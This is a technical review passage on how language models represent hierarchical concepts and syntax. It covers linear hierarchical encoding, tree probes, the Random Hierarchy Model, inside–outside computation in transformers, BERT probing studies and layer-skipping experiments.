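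In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for the link between child and parent in these layers. Their method also handles names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which a method based on unembedding vectors can't. They collected hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. The places, for example, run from cities through countries and regions to continents.

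Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, treats the model's own processing as roughly linear over a stretch of layers. In Llama 3.1 8B it works as follows:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt that asks for the parent of an item such as "Osaka". They take the vector *s* for its last token at layer 12, and the vector *o* for the parent, "Japan", at layer 21.
2. They measure how small changes in *s* would change *o*, and average the results over eight examples. This gives a linear map, *o ≈ Ws + b*, for one domain and one level of the hierarchy.
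3. They run the map backwards from the parent's vector. The result is a direction at layer 12 that vectors for places in Japan should point along.
4. To classify a new item, they choose the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the item's vector.

The maps were trained and tested on different branches of each hierarchy. For places, the training branches were Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test branches were Asia and Africa. To score well, a map must therefore capture more than features specific to the training branches, such as what French towns have in common.

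They also tried to change the model's answer. For an item with the parent "India", they subtracted the India direction from its vector at every layer, added the Japan direction, and counted a success if "Japan" became more probable than "India". This worked for the Indian town of Silvassa. A similar change made the model call the baseball player Hank Aaron a soccer player, but it still called LeBron James a basketball player when the target was "tennis player".

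The table shows accuracy followed by the success rate of interventions, both in per cent, for items that all four models already classified correctly:

| Model | Places | Research topics | People | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76 / 63 | 69 / 14 | 92 / 69 | 96 / 75 | 90 / 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 / 65 | 53 / 12 | 88 / 64 | 96 / 52 | 75 / 53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 / 55 | 62 / 19 | 92 / 46 | 98 / 52 | 81 / 35 |
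| Qwen3 14B | 76 / 55 | 58 / 12 | 85 / 25 | 90 / 46 | 80 / 12 |

The accuracies are averaged over the levels of each hierarchy and are not corrected for guessing, which is easier near the top, where there are only a few categories. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method still did better than two simpler methods in every domain, on both measures. One was a linear classifier, which had the advantage of seeing some of the test data, and the other averaged the vectors for each parent's children.

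Interventions had weak effects for research topics in every model, and for people and organisms in Qwen3 14B. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations that drive predictions in Qwen3 14B may not be linear. In that model, the simple averages were slightly better than the learned maps at changing answers about places and organisms. Success also depended on the prompt. On its own test items, Llama 3.2 3B succeeded 17% of the time for research topics with a multiple-choice prompt and 34% of the time with sentences of the form "X is a Y".

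The researchers kept only the links that a model got right in a multiple-choice test. For Llama 3.1 8B, this kept 25,037 of the 27,971 lowest-level entries for places, but only 1,959 of 4,464 for research topics. The accuracies therefore measure how well a linear map recovers facts that a model knows, not how much of a taxonomy it knows.

These results also do not establish that the model stores a single consistent tree, because each level has its own map and the answers can conflict. For example, the maps placed the Chinese city of Leping in India at one level and in Eastern Asia at the next. They correctly classified "dolphin" as a cetacean, but then classified it as a fish.

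Accuracy and intervention success were highest when the researchers limited the inverse map to between 128 and 256 dimensions, depending on which of the four models they used, or about 4% to 5% of the full vector. These subspaces differed between domains. Maps from one domain often classified items in another fairly well, but interventions were much less effective across domains and almost never worked for some pairs.

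The subspaces differ, but Sakata and colleagues report that the arrangement inside them is similar. Vectors for parent concepts formed clusters by branch, such as Africa and Asia, and often varied by level within a branch. To compare whole arrangements, the researchers connected points that were within a set distance of each other, then recorded how clusters merged and loops formed as they increased that distance. The average difference between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text, though I would not rely heavily on that comparison.

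The hierarchy vectors had passed through the inverse map and an averaging step, while the ordinary noun vectors came straight from the model, so this processing could explain some of the gap. A fairer control would apply the same steps to hierarchies with scrambled parents.

### Trees that exist only in the prompt

The categories discussed so far appeared many times in the models' training text, so co-occurrence could explain much of the results. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used trees whose structure the model had to work out from the prompt. Each prompt showed a small binary tree of three or seven nodes, labelled with randomly assigned numbers, so training text could not have taught the model which number sits above which. The model had to find the shortest path between two nodes, or through three in order.

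The researchers recorded a model's vectors as it wrote the nodes of its answer, and reduced them to their ten strongest directions of variation. They then trained two linear probes:

- The distance probe projects the vectors into a space of up to five dimensions, where the straight-line distance between two nodes should match the number of links between them in the tree.
- The depth probe finds a single direction along which a node's position should match its level.

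Both probes did much better than versions trained on shuffled nodes. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes out its reasoning before answering, they were most accurate around layers 25 to 35, and more accurate when the model's answer was fully correct. On larger trees, with three or four levels below the root, the distance probe continued to work well, but the depth probe's correlation with true depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that a model can work out distance from the relation between two nodes, whereas depth requires it to keep track of the root.

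To test whether the model uses this information, they erased the six dimensions that the probes had found at layer 31 and had the model answer again. Accuracy fell about as much as when they erased the six strongest directions of variation in the model's written reasoning. It fell slightly more when they erased the six strongest directions among the node vectors. This shows that the erased dimensions affect the model's answers, but not that they do so because they encode the tree. The probes were limited to the ten strongest directions among the node vectors, so erasing the dimensions they found may also have removed other information about the nodes, such as each node's number.

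The signal was weaker in mathematical reasoning. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the researchers used another language model to label which steps of a written solution depended on which earlier ones, and treated these dependencies as the hierarchy. In the reasoning model, the best correlations on correctly solved problems were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Erasing the distance subspace lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a random subspace of the same size. In a 14-billion-parameter chat model, accuracy fell by 33.8 points with the distance subspace erased and 6.2 with a random one erased.

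On questions about common ancestors from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks, the model kept 52% of its correct answers after the erasure, compared with 73% after a random one. The erasure also corrected some wrong answers, so the net loss was smaller. Depth was easier to read than distance in both of these settings, the reverse of the result for larger trees. In the word problems, this could partly reflect the order of the text. A step that depends on many others usually comes late in a solution, so a probe that tracked only position would appear to track depth.

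## How can a network learn nested phrase structure from correlations?

Phrases are harder to learn from counts than categories are, because a phrase has no token of its own. A model can learn which words appear with "bird", but a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet" has unmarked boundaries, and most long phrases are too rare to count. To find out how a network could get around this, researchers use artificial languages, in which they know every hidden phrase and can calculate every correlation.

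Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of languages with nested phrase structure. In their explanation, short groups of symbols with the same parent have the same correlations with whatever the network must predict, so a learner can replace each of these groups with the same new symbol. It can then repeat the process with the new symbols.

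### A language made from random rules

A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules for replacing one symbol with a string of others, regardless of what surrounds it. For example, a rule might replace "noun phrase" with "article, noun". Only the final symbols, the tokens, appear in the finished text, and the rest are hidden.

The Random Hierarchy Model generates a string as follows:

1. Pick a class label, which is the symbol at the top of the tree.
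2. Replace it with one of its *m* tuples, each containing *s* symbols from the level below.
3. Replace each of those symbols with one of its own *m* tuples, and continue until there have been *L* rounds of replacement.

The rules are chosen at random and then stay fixed. Each level has its own vocabulary of *v* symbols, and no tuple has more than one parent. Tuples with the same parent are called *synonyms* because exchanging them never changes the label.

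With pairs (*s* = 2) and three levels, every string has eight tokens. Generating a string takes seven choices of rule, one at the top, two at the next level and four at the bottom. If each choice has four options, each label can produce 4⁷ = 16,384 strings, and ten labels can produce 163,840. The network trains on some of these strings with their labels and has to label the others.

### Finding hidden symbols by counting

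Suppose the hidden symbol A becomes *ab* or *cd*, and B becomes *ac* or *bd*, with both options equally likely. After A, the next token is *x* 80% of the time and *y* 20% of the time. After B, the percentages are the other way round. In 1,000 strings, half with A and half with B, the expected counts are:

| Pair | Followed by *x* | Followed by *y* |
|---|---|---|
| *ab* | 200 | 50 |
| *cd* | 200 | 50 |
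| *ac* | 50 | 200 |
| *bd* | 50 | 200 |

The rows for *ab* and *cd* match although the pairs share no letters, and the rows for *ab* and *ac* differ although both pairs start with *a*. Grouping the pairs by what follows them therefore recovers A and B, which never appear in the text.

The learner can now rewrite the text using the new symbols. The strings *abac*, *abbd*, *cdac* and *cdbd* all become AB, so anything it learns about AB from two of them also applies to the other two, even if it has never seen them. It can then compare what follows AB with what follows BA, and group those pairs in the same way. The method works equally well with class labels in place of *x* and *y*.

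Random variation limits what a learner can find this way. In a sample of 20 strings, each pair appears only about five times. A pair with a true split of four to one would come out three to two about a fifth of the time, so *ab* could easily look like *ac*.

### How many examples it takes

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the necessary sample by comparing the real differences between classes with this random variation.

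For one class and one position in the string, a choice among *m* rules at each of the *L* levels determines which tuple appears, so there are *m*ᴸ routes from the label to that position. These routes lead to *mv* possible tuples, with an average of *m*ᴸ/(*mv*) routes each. Because the rules are random, some tuples have more routes than others. The typical difference, as a proportion of the average, is one divided by the square root of the average. This difference is the signal, because it makes a tuple more common in some classes than in others.

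Let *n* be the number of classes and *P* the number of training examples. About *P*/(*nmv*) of the examples belong to a given class and have a given tuple in that position. The sampling noise, again as a proportion, is one divided by the square root of that number. The signal is larger than the noise when

*P*/(*nmv*) > *m*ᴸ/(*mv*), which simplifies to *P* > *n m*ᴸ.

For ten classes, four rules per symbol and three levels, this gives 10 × 4³ = 640 examples, or 0.4% of the 163,840 possible strings. A fourth level would raise the requirement to 2,560 examples and the number of possible strings to about 10.7 billion. The derivation assumes that *m* is large, so 640 is a rough estimate.

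The researchers tested the formula on convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, and on deep multilayer perceptrons. Neither is a language model. In both cases the error fell sharply at about *n m*ᴸ examples. Two-layer networks needed a substantial fraction of all possible strings. Depth alone wasn't sufficient, because deep networks trained in a way that prevented them from learning features also needed an exponentially growing number of examples.

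To see whether the successful networks had merged synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced tuples in the input with synonyms and measured how much each layer's representation changed. Sensitivity to these swaps disappeared at about the same number of training examples as the errors did. Swaps at the lowest level stopped affecting the representations from the second layer onwards, and swaps one level higher from the third. This test is more informative than a successful probe because it shows that the layer has discarded a distinction irrelevant to the task.

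### A hierarchy that leaves no trace in the counts

The method fails if all the tuples have the same correlations. In the parity task, for example, a network must decide whether a string of four binary digits has an even or odd number of 1s. The task has a simple hierarchy, since 00 and 11 are even pairs, 01 and 10 are odd pairs, and the two results combine by the same rule. But a string starting with 00 is even if it continues with 00 or 11 and odd if it continues with 01 or 10. Every other starting pair also leads to equal numbers of even and odd strings, so counting pairs can't reveal which ones belong together.

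A pair of symbols can carry a signal about its parent even when neither symbol does alone. For example, if A became *ab* or *ba* and B became *aa* or *bb*, both letters would be equally common in each position under either parent, but the counts for whole pairs would still separate A from B. To remove this signal as well, Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of their model in which every tuple, at every level, was equally common in all classes. Deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing on this version, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings.

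So a hierarchy can be present in the data and still be practically impossible to learn. To be learnable, it must also make some short sequences more frequent than others. Random rules usually do this by chance, so typical grammars in this family are learnable.

### From class labels to the next token

A language model has no class labels to learn from. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) extended the account to text by having networks predict the last token of each string. That token replaces the label, and earlier tuples count as synonyms if they have the same correlations with it.

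These correlations weaken in steps. The last token correlates most strongly with the tokens that share its immediate parent, less strongly with those that share only a grandparent, and so on up the tree. A small training set is enough to detect the strong nearby correlations, while the distant ones are lost in sampling noise. Detecting correlations between tokens whose nearest common ancestor is *ℓ* levels up takes about

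*P* = *v m*^(2*ℓ* − 1) / (1 − *m*/*v*^(*s* − 1))

examples. The numerator counts the choices that determine both tokens. There are *v* possible ancestors and *m* rules for the ancestor, followed by *m* rules on each of the two branches at every remaining level.

In their main experiment the strings had eight tokens, arranged in pairs over three levels, with 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol. Putting these values into the formulas gives:

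| Preceding tokens the model can use | Training examples needed | Average number of possible last tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 32 |
| 1 | about 340 | 8.7 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 7 | about 1.4 million | 1.7 |

Each new level takes 64 times as much data as the one before. Even so, 1.4 million strings is only about 2% of the 67 million the grammar can produce.

The loss of three-layer transformers, which measures how poorly they predict the last token, fell in steps that roughly matched these predictions. When Cagnetta and Wyart gave the models only the last few tokens, the loss stopped falling at the corresponding step, so the further improvement came from using more distant context. In convolutional networks, they changed the rule applied to a hidden symbol while keeping the symbol the same. The higher layers stopped responding to this change once the networks had trained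 on about the number of examples predicted for each level.

In the classification task, by contrast, the networks learned all the levels at once. The label is at the top of the tree, so its weakest correlations are with the tuples at the bottom. A training set large enough to reveal those correlations is more than large enough to reveal the ones at the levels above.

Cagnetta and Wyart then looked for the same relation between data and distance by training small transformers to predict single characters in lines from Shakespeare and articles from Wikipedia. In the Shakespeare text, correlations fell with distance *t* roughly as *t* to the power −1.4. The theory then implies that doubling the usable context takes about seven times as much data. The loss for each context length levelled off at a point that agreed with this, and the Wikipedia results supported the same relation. This is good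 evidence that weak long-range correlations limit what a model can learn from a given amount of text, but not that the models built a tree, because the prediction requires only that correlations fall with distance, which could happen in text without any phrases.

### When the shape of the tree is also unknown

The original model makes the learner's task easier by using the same tree for every string. If all strings consist of pairs, tokens 1 and 2 always belong together, and so do tokens 3 and 4. Words in real sentences have no such fixed grouping. In "The complex houses married soldiers", a reader may take "the complex houses" for a noun phrase before realizing that "houses" is the verb.

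*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) varies the shape of the tree by giving each symbol some rules that produce pairs and others that produce triples. With three levels, strings are 8 to 27 tokens long. A sequence such as *abc* might be a triple produced by one rule, or the pair *ab* followed by the start of another group.

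They showed that grouping by correlation can still recover the rules. Their algorithm correlates pairs and triples of adjacent tokens with the label, infers the lowest-level rules, uses them to mark where each hidden symbol could occur, and then repeats the process one level up. The number of examples it needs grows as a power of the vocabulary size and the number of rules. When convolutional networks and transformers were trained to predict the label, the number of examples they needed grew in the same way.

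(Position can vary in another way too. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, put blank symbols among the informative ones, so that the informative symbols could shift. With one blank for each informative symbol, a convolutional network needed roughly four times as many examples, whatever the number of levels.)

### The inside–outside algorithm

If the rules are known but the tree is uncertain, the standard method is the *inside–outside algorithm*, which James Baker published in 1979. It makes the best possible prediction of a missing token without listing every tree.

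Suppose the toy grammar has one more hidden symbol, C, which becomes *abd*. A sentence may consist of C followed by B, but not C followed by A. The task is to fill the gap in *abda_*.

The inside pass works up from the tokens, recording which symbols could have produced each stretch of text. It finds A at *ab*, B at *bd* and C at *abd*. The last two positions could be A, if the missing token is *b*, or B, if it is *c*. Some of these matches cannot be part of a parse of the whole sentence. If *ab* were A, the rest of the sentence would have to start with *da*, and no rule allows that. If *bd* were B, the first *a* would be left over.

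The outside pass works down from the top and checks each possibility against the rest of the sentence. Only C fits at the beginning. B can follow C but A can't, so the last pair must be *ac* and the missing token is *c*.

The full algorithm uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The inside pass calculates the probability that a symbol *z* produces a given stretch of text. For each rule that turns *z* into a pair *pq*, and each place where the stretch could divide, it multiplies the probability of the rule by the probabilities that *p* produces the left part and *q* produces the right part. It then adds up these products. The outside pass calculates the probability of everything around a stretch together with a given symbol at that stretch. At the position of the missing token, these values give the relative probability of each candidate.

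### How transformers acquire it

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained models similar to GPT-2, with six or twelve layers, on one grammar with variable trees. The grammar had three levels and eight symbols per level, with two pair rules and 16 triple rules for each symbol. The models learned to predict the last token of each sentence and received no information about the hidden symbols.

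Parley tested them on 27-token sentences made entirely of triples. Only about one training sentence in 8,000 had this shape, and the grammar can produce more than 10¹⁶ such sentences, so memorization could not have given good results.

The loss fell in four stages:

- **Stage 1a.** The model uses only the last two tokens it can see. It cannot tell whether the sentence ends with a triple or with a pair that happens to follow some other token. By Parley's estimate, this confusion multiplies the effective number of candidates for the last token by about 1.7.
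- **Stage 1b.** The model recognizes the hidden symbol behind the triple just before the final one. Two grammatical triples in a row are unlikely to occur by accident, so it can now treat the last three tokens as a real triple.
- **Stage 2.** The model also recognizes the triple before that. It can combine the last nine tokens using two levels of rules.
- **Stage 3.** The model uses all three levels and the whole sentence, and its loss approaches the best possible value.

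Parley used the grammar to calculate the loss expected at each stage, and the measured curves levelled off close to these values. Linear probes supported the interpretation. The hidden symbol for tokens 22 to 24 became readable by stage 1b, the one for tokens 19 to 21 at stage 2, and the more abstract symbol covering the first nine tokens at stage 3.

In the fully trained models, the probes could read the most abstract symbol from around the middle layer onward. Another set of probes predicted the last token from each layer, and their predictions improved mainly in the second half of the network, after the abstract symbol had become readable. The inside–outside algorithm would produce the same order, with an upward pass in the first half and a downward pass in the second.

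In models trained only on sentences made of triples, where the tree is fixed, three layers were sufficient, and the best prediction using *k* levels of rules was instead readable after layer *k*. Three-layer models trained on variable trees never reached the best possible loss, even when Parley made them wider and trained them for much longer. Six layers were enough, and twelve brought almost no further benefit. Uncertainty about the tree, not just its number of levels, seems to account for the extra layers.

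The inside–outside interpretation is still an inference from the loss values and the order in which information becomes readable. Parley did not change the hidden symbols inside the model to see whether its predictions changed. The models also learned to predict only the last token, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict every token.

### Other transformers trained on grammars

Earlier work had found signs of parsing in fully trained transformers. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained transformers on artificial context-free grammars. Linear probes could recover the hidden symbols, and the attention patterns resembled a parser that builds a tree from the bottom up. Parley objects that these experiments reveal little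 about how the models learned to do this or how the work is divided among the layers.

Nandakumar and colleagues designed a transformer for such grammars by hand. Its number of layers grows in proportion to the number of levels in the grammar, and each hidden symbol has its own direction in the residual stream. This proves that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training would find it. The design also needs more neurons for every additional tree shape. Parley's three-level grammar has 1,872 shapes, and the number grows extremely fast with depth. The inside–outside algorithm avoids this problem.

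Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, used the Random Hierarchy Model to study which layers respond most to tree structure. Liu defined a layer's specialization as how much its attention varied with the positions of tokens in the tree. In six-layer models that predict the next token, specialization on the hardest test was highest in the first layer, at 0.51. In models that fill in masked tokens using context from both sides, it was highest in the last layer, also at 0.51.

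This does not necessarily contradict Parley's finding that abstract information appears halfway up, because the two studies measured different things. A first layer could attend very selectively to neighbouring tokens without representing any abstract symbol. Liu's evidence is also weaker than Parley's. Average specialization rose quickly early in training and levelled off as the models began to generalize, but Liu acknowledges that it would take interventions to show that one caused the other. Liu also infers from the two scores of 0.51 that the models performed equally well, although the scores describe attention patterns, not accuracy.

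### What these grammars leave out

Cagnetta and Wyart did not prove that ordinary training makes a deep network follow their strategy. Parley cites a 2026 proof by Ren and colleagues for convolutional networks trained one layer at a time on fixed trees, but nobody has extended it to variable trees.

The languages are also much simpler than English. Cagnetta and Wyart point out that context-free rules describe most but not all natural-language syntax, and that real rules are not equally probable. Variable trees remove one of the original simplifications but still give every branch the same number of levels. Each level also has its own vocabulary, so no symbol can contain another of the same type, whereas an English clause can contain another clause, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat".

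Nandakumar and colleagues also exclude this kind of recursion from their grammars. They argue that the restriction is realistic because limits on human memory make deep nesting rare. Yao and Koller found that transformers failed on phrases nested more deeply than those in their training examples, but the restriction means these experiments cannot test for that failure. Parley's test used an unfamiliar tree shape, but the depth was the same as in training.

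Synonyms in these grammars are perfectly interchangeable, while phrases of the same type in English usually are not. "The keys" and "the cabinet" are both noun phrases, but only "the keys" can be the subject of "are". Subject matter also affects which words occur together. A learner that grouped phrases by the words around them might put "the old ship" with "sailed away", because both appear in stories about the sea, instead of with "the old house", another noun phrase.

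In ordinary text, a network can also rely on rules simpler than a tree. Random grammars have few such shortcuts, so a network that does well on them with limited data almost has to recover the hidden symbols. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical rule and a simpler one, and neither transformers nor an older type of network consistently preferred the hierarchical rule. Much of English also fits both kinds of rule. In "The keys are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", which is both its subject and the nearest noun before it, so the sentence fits either rule.

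## Do deeper layers hold more abstract structure?

Deeper layers hold more abstract structure up to a point. In the models researchers have examined, grammatical structure becomes easier to read from the vectors until around the middle layers, and then harder. The later layers seem to work mostly on choosing the next token, and there is little sign that models use more layers for harder problems.

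The idea that deeper layers are more abstract came from researchers who trained probes on each layer to look for sentence structure.

### The order that probes found in BERT

Older software for analysing text ran a fixed series of steps, called a pipeline. It labelled each word's part of speech, parsed the sentence, worked out who did what to whom, and then decided which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for the same order in BERT, a Google transformer trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

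They trained a series of probes for each kind of information. The first probe received only the starting word vectors, and each later probe received one more layer along with all the layers below it. If *Δ(ℓ)* is the improvement in the score when layer *ℓ* becomes available, the average layer at which the probe succeeds is roughly

*Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)*.

For example, if layer 2 raised the score by 6 points, layer 8 raised it by another 3 and no other layer helped, the average would be (2 × 6 + 8 × 3) / 9 = 4.

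In the 24-layer version of BERT, the order matched the pipeline: parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical links between words, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. The 12-layer version had the same general order, with each kind of information at about the same relative depth.

This order holds only on average. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled Toronto as a city. They labeled it as a sports team only in later layers, after they had labeled it as what "he" smoked, so the supposedly higher-level information about Toronto's role in the sentence came before the correct entity type.

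The averages also depend on how many easy cases each task contains. In one set of sentences, 89% of the part-of-speech labels were correct before any layer had processed the text. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in the first seven layers, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to shortcuts based on shallow statistics. A task can therefore have a low average because many of its examples are easy, even if the hard ones require many more layers.

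### A sentence tree in the distances between words

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's vectors contain the whole dependency tree of a sentence. In a dependency tree, every word except the one at the top is linked to the word it depends on. For example, in "The dog that chased cats slept", "dog" depends on "slept", "chased" depends on "dog", and "cats" depends on "chased".

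Their structural probe is a matrix *B*. For two words with vectors *hᵢ* and *hⱼ*, it defines a squared distance:

*d² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ)) · (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))*.

The researchers adjusted *B* until this number was as close as possible to the number of links between the two words, averaged over all pairs of words in many sentences. The same matrix had to work for every sentence. For the example, it could succeed by giving four of the words these positions:

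| Word | Position after applying *B* | Squared distance from "slept" | Links from "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| slept | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| chased | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| cats | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

Each link runs at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. "Cats" is next to "slept" in the text but three links away from it in the tree, while "dog" is one link away from "slept". A model that used this geometry could identify the dog as the one that slept.

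Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by using its predicted distances to join the words of each test sentence into a tree. In the 24-layer BERT, layers 15 and 16 gave the best results, with 82.5% of the links correct at layer 15. Linking every word to the next one gets 48.9%, and a probe on an untrained network that mixed simple word vectors got 59.8%. The probe needed only 64 to 128 of the 1,024 dimensions, so the tree takes up a small part of the space. A second matrix was trained so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector gave the word's depth in the tree. It correctly identified the top word in 90.1% of sentences at layer 16.

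### Later studies of syntax

Most of what researchers know about syntax in transformers still comes from BERT and similar models. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 studies that had appeared by July 2025. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and 69% of the studies tested only English.

In the review, 56 probing studies reported where syntax was easiest to read, most often naming the middle layers. They usually described syntactic information as stronger in these layers, not exclusive to them. Graichen and colleagues favour an account of gradual, overlapping changes over a strict pipeline. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) had already found that the order in a Dutch version of BERT resembled the pipeline, but that useful information for a single task was spread over several layers, and that nouns and adjectives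 became harder to identify in the later ones.

A peak for syntax in the middle layers rules out the simplest version of the claim, that abstraction keeps increasing with depth. Syntax is abstract structure, so if that version were true, the last layers should show it at least as clearly as the middle ones.

Of the 147 probing studies in the review that reported an outcome, 85% recovered syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues conclude that these models have substantial knowledge of syntax, even allowing for a bias towards publishing positive results. But probes succeeded about equally often for all kinds of syntax, whereas the models themselves handled agreement well and were less reliable with words such as "ever", which usually need a negative context. A probe's success is therefore a poor guide to how well a model uses a given kind of syntax.

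In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 open models and compared the probes' accuracy with the models' performance on BLiMP, a set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probes' accuracy did not clearly predict which models would prefer the grammatical sentences.

### How much does the probe learn by itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn a task that the model never learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "dog" might always be labelled an adverb and "ran" a plural noun. The model could not have learned these labels from its training text, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing the label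 for each word.

They called the difference between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones *selectivity*. These are the results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the MLP can memorize nearly any labelling, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. For grammatical links between words, an MLP probe did slightly better on the random task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

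Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognize from the first layer, which helps a probe memorize. Differences in probe accuracy between layers may therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can identify the word from each layer.

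Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table could solve them because each word always has the same random label, whereas in real part-of-speech tagging a word like "watch" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model. This accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so selectivity is only a rough guide.

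Even a perfectly selective probe can't show that the model uses the information it detects. Showing that requires an intervention, which only 19% of the studies in Graichen and colleagues' review used. In one of these, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) located a mechanism for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B. When they steered the relevant activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, the model changed its prediction between singular and plural verbs.

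In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) used an intervention to test the idea that syntax appears in early layers and meaning in later ones. They first found, without needing a probe, that the direction of other tokens' vectors relative to certain tokens, which they call magnets, predicts the length of those vectors. Vectors are short near a "repelling" magnet and long near an "attracting" one. In the early layers of five models, including BERT and Llama 3.2 3B, the repelling magnets tended to be function words such as "the" and "and".

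The researchers then trained BERT further on specific tasks and replaced the strong magnets' vectors with zeros. Removing the early repelling magnets reduced part-of-speech accuracy from 91% to below 10% but did not harm performance on judging whether a text was positive or negative, a task based on meaning. Removing the late attracting magnets produced the opposite pattern.

This supports the view that deeper layers hold more abstract structure, but the two tasks differ in more than abstraction. Part-of-speech tagging needs a label for every word, so erasing many words early is bound to damage it, while a judgement about the whole text may survive. In the second task, the late magnets were often opinion words such as "amazing".

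### What changes when a layer is missing

Probes test what information each layer contains. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested whether the layers build on one another, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and compared what every later layer added to the residual stream in the two runs. Their score for each later layer is the size of the difference divided by the size of that layer's normal contribution.

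In the toy transformer with two matrices, the second layer normally adds *xB + xAB*, but it adds only *xB* if the first layer is missing. The difference is *xAB*, so the score measures computational hierarchy directly. Because a model might need some steps only occasionally, the researchers recorded the largest change across all tokens and prompts.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, although it changed the model's predictions about as much. The late layers therefore do useful work largely independently of one another.

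In a second version of the experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only for tokens up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. If the model needed an intermediate result from a late layer to process later tokens, skipping that layer should have affected them. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

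Two other measurements changed at about the same depth. From the middle onwards, layers added less to the residual stream relative to its size, and what they added tended to point in the same direction as the stream, which strengthens features already present. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at every layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Around the middle, these predictions began to move sharply towards the final one.

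Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the probabilities for the current token. Most of their experiments used only ten prompts from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They chose mathematics because earlier studies had found it especially sensitive to missing layers, so layers that depend on each other should have been easier to find there. The results were similar in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and in two Qwen 3 models.

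The division into a first half that builds and a second half that refines does not hold for every model. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to collect information without building on each other's results from earlier tokens, and the model began to combine that information only at around layer 40.

### Harder problems don't seem to use more layers

If a model solves a problem step by step across its layers, it should carry out later steps in later layers. To calculate 4 + 7 − 2 this way, it would need the 4 and the 7 early and could use the 2 later. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing one token's vector at one layer with an average vector and checking whether the answer changed, a method they call residual erasure. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and erasing them later had little effect.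 The result was less clear for a question that required two linked facts, but it also showed the second half of the network doing little useful work.

Residual erasure can miss some steps. If the model had copied all the numbers to the final token by the middle layers, erasing the originals would no longer affect its answer, even if the model had not yet done the calculation. The skipping experiments make this less likely, because a long calculation in the second half of the layers would require those layers to depend on each other.

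For a more systematic test, the researchers defined a *depth score*. If *e(ℓ)* is the average effect of skipping layer *ℓ* on later computations for future tokens, the score is

*d = Σ ℓ e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)*.

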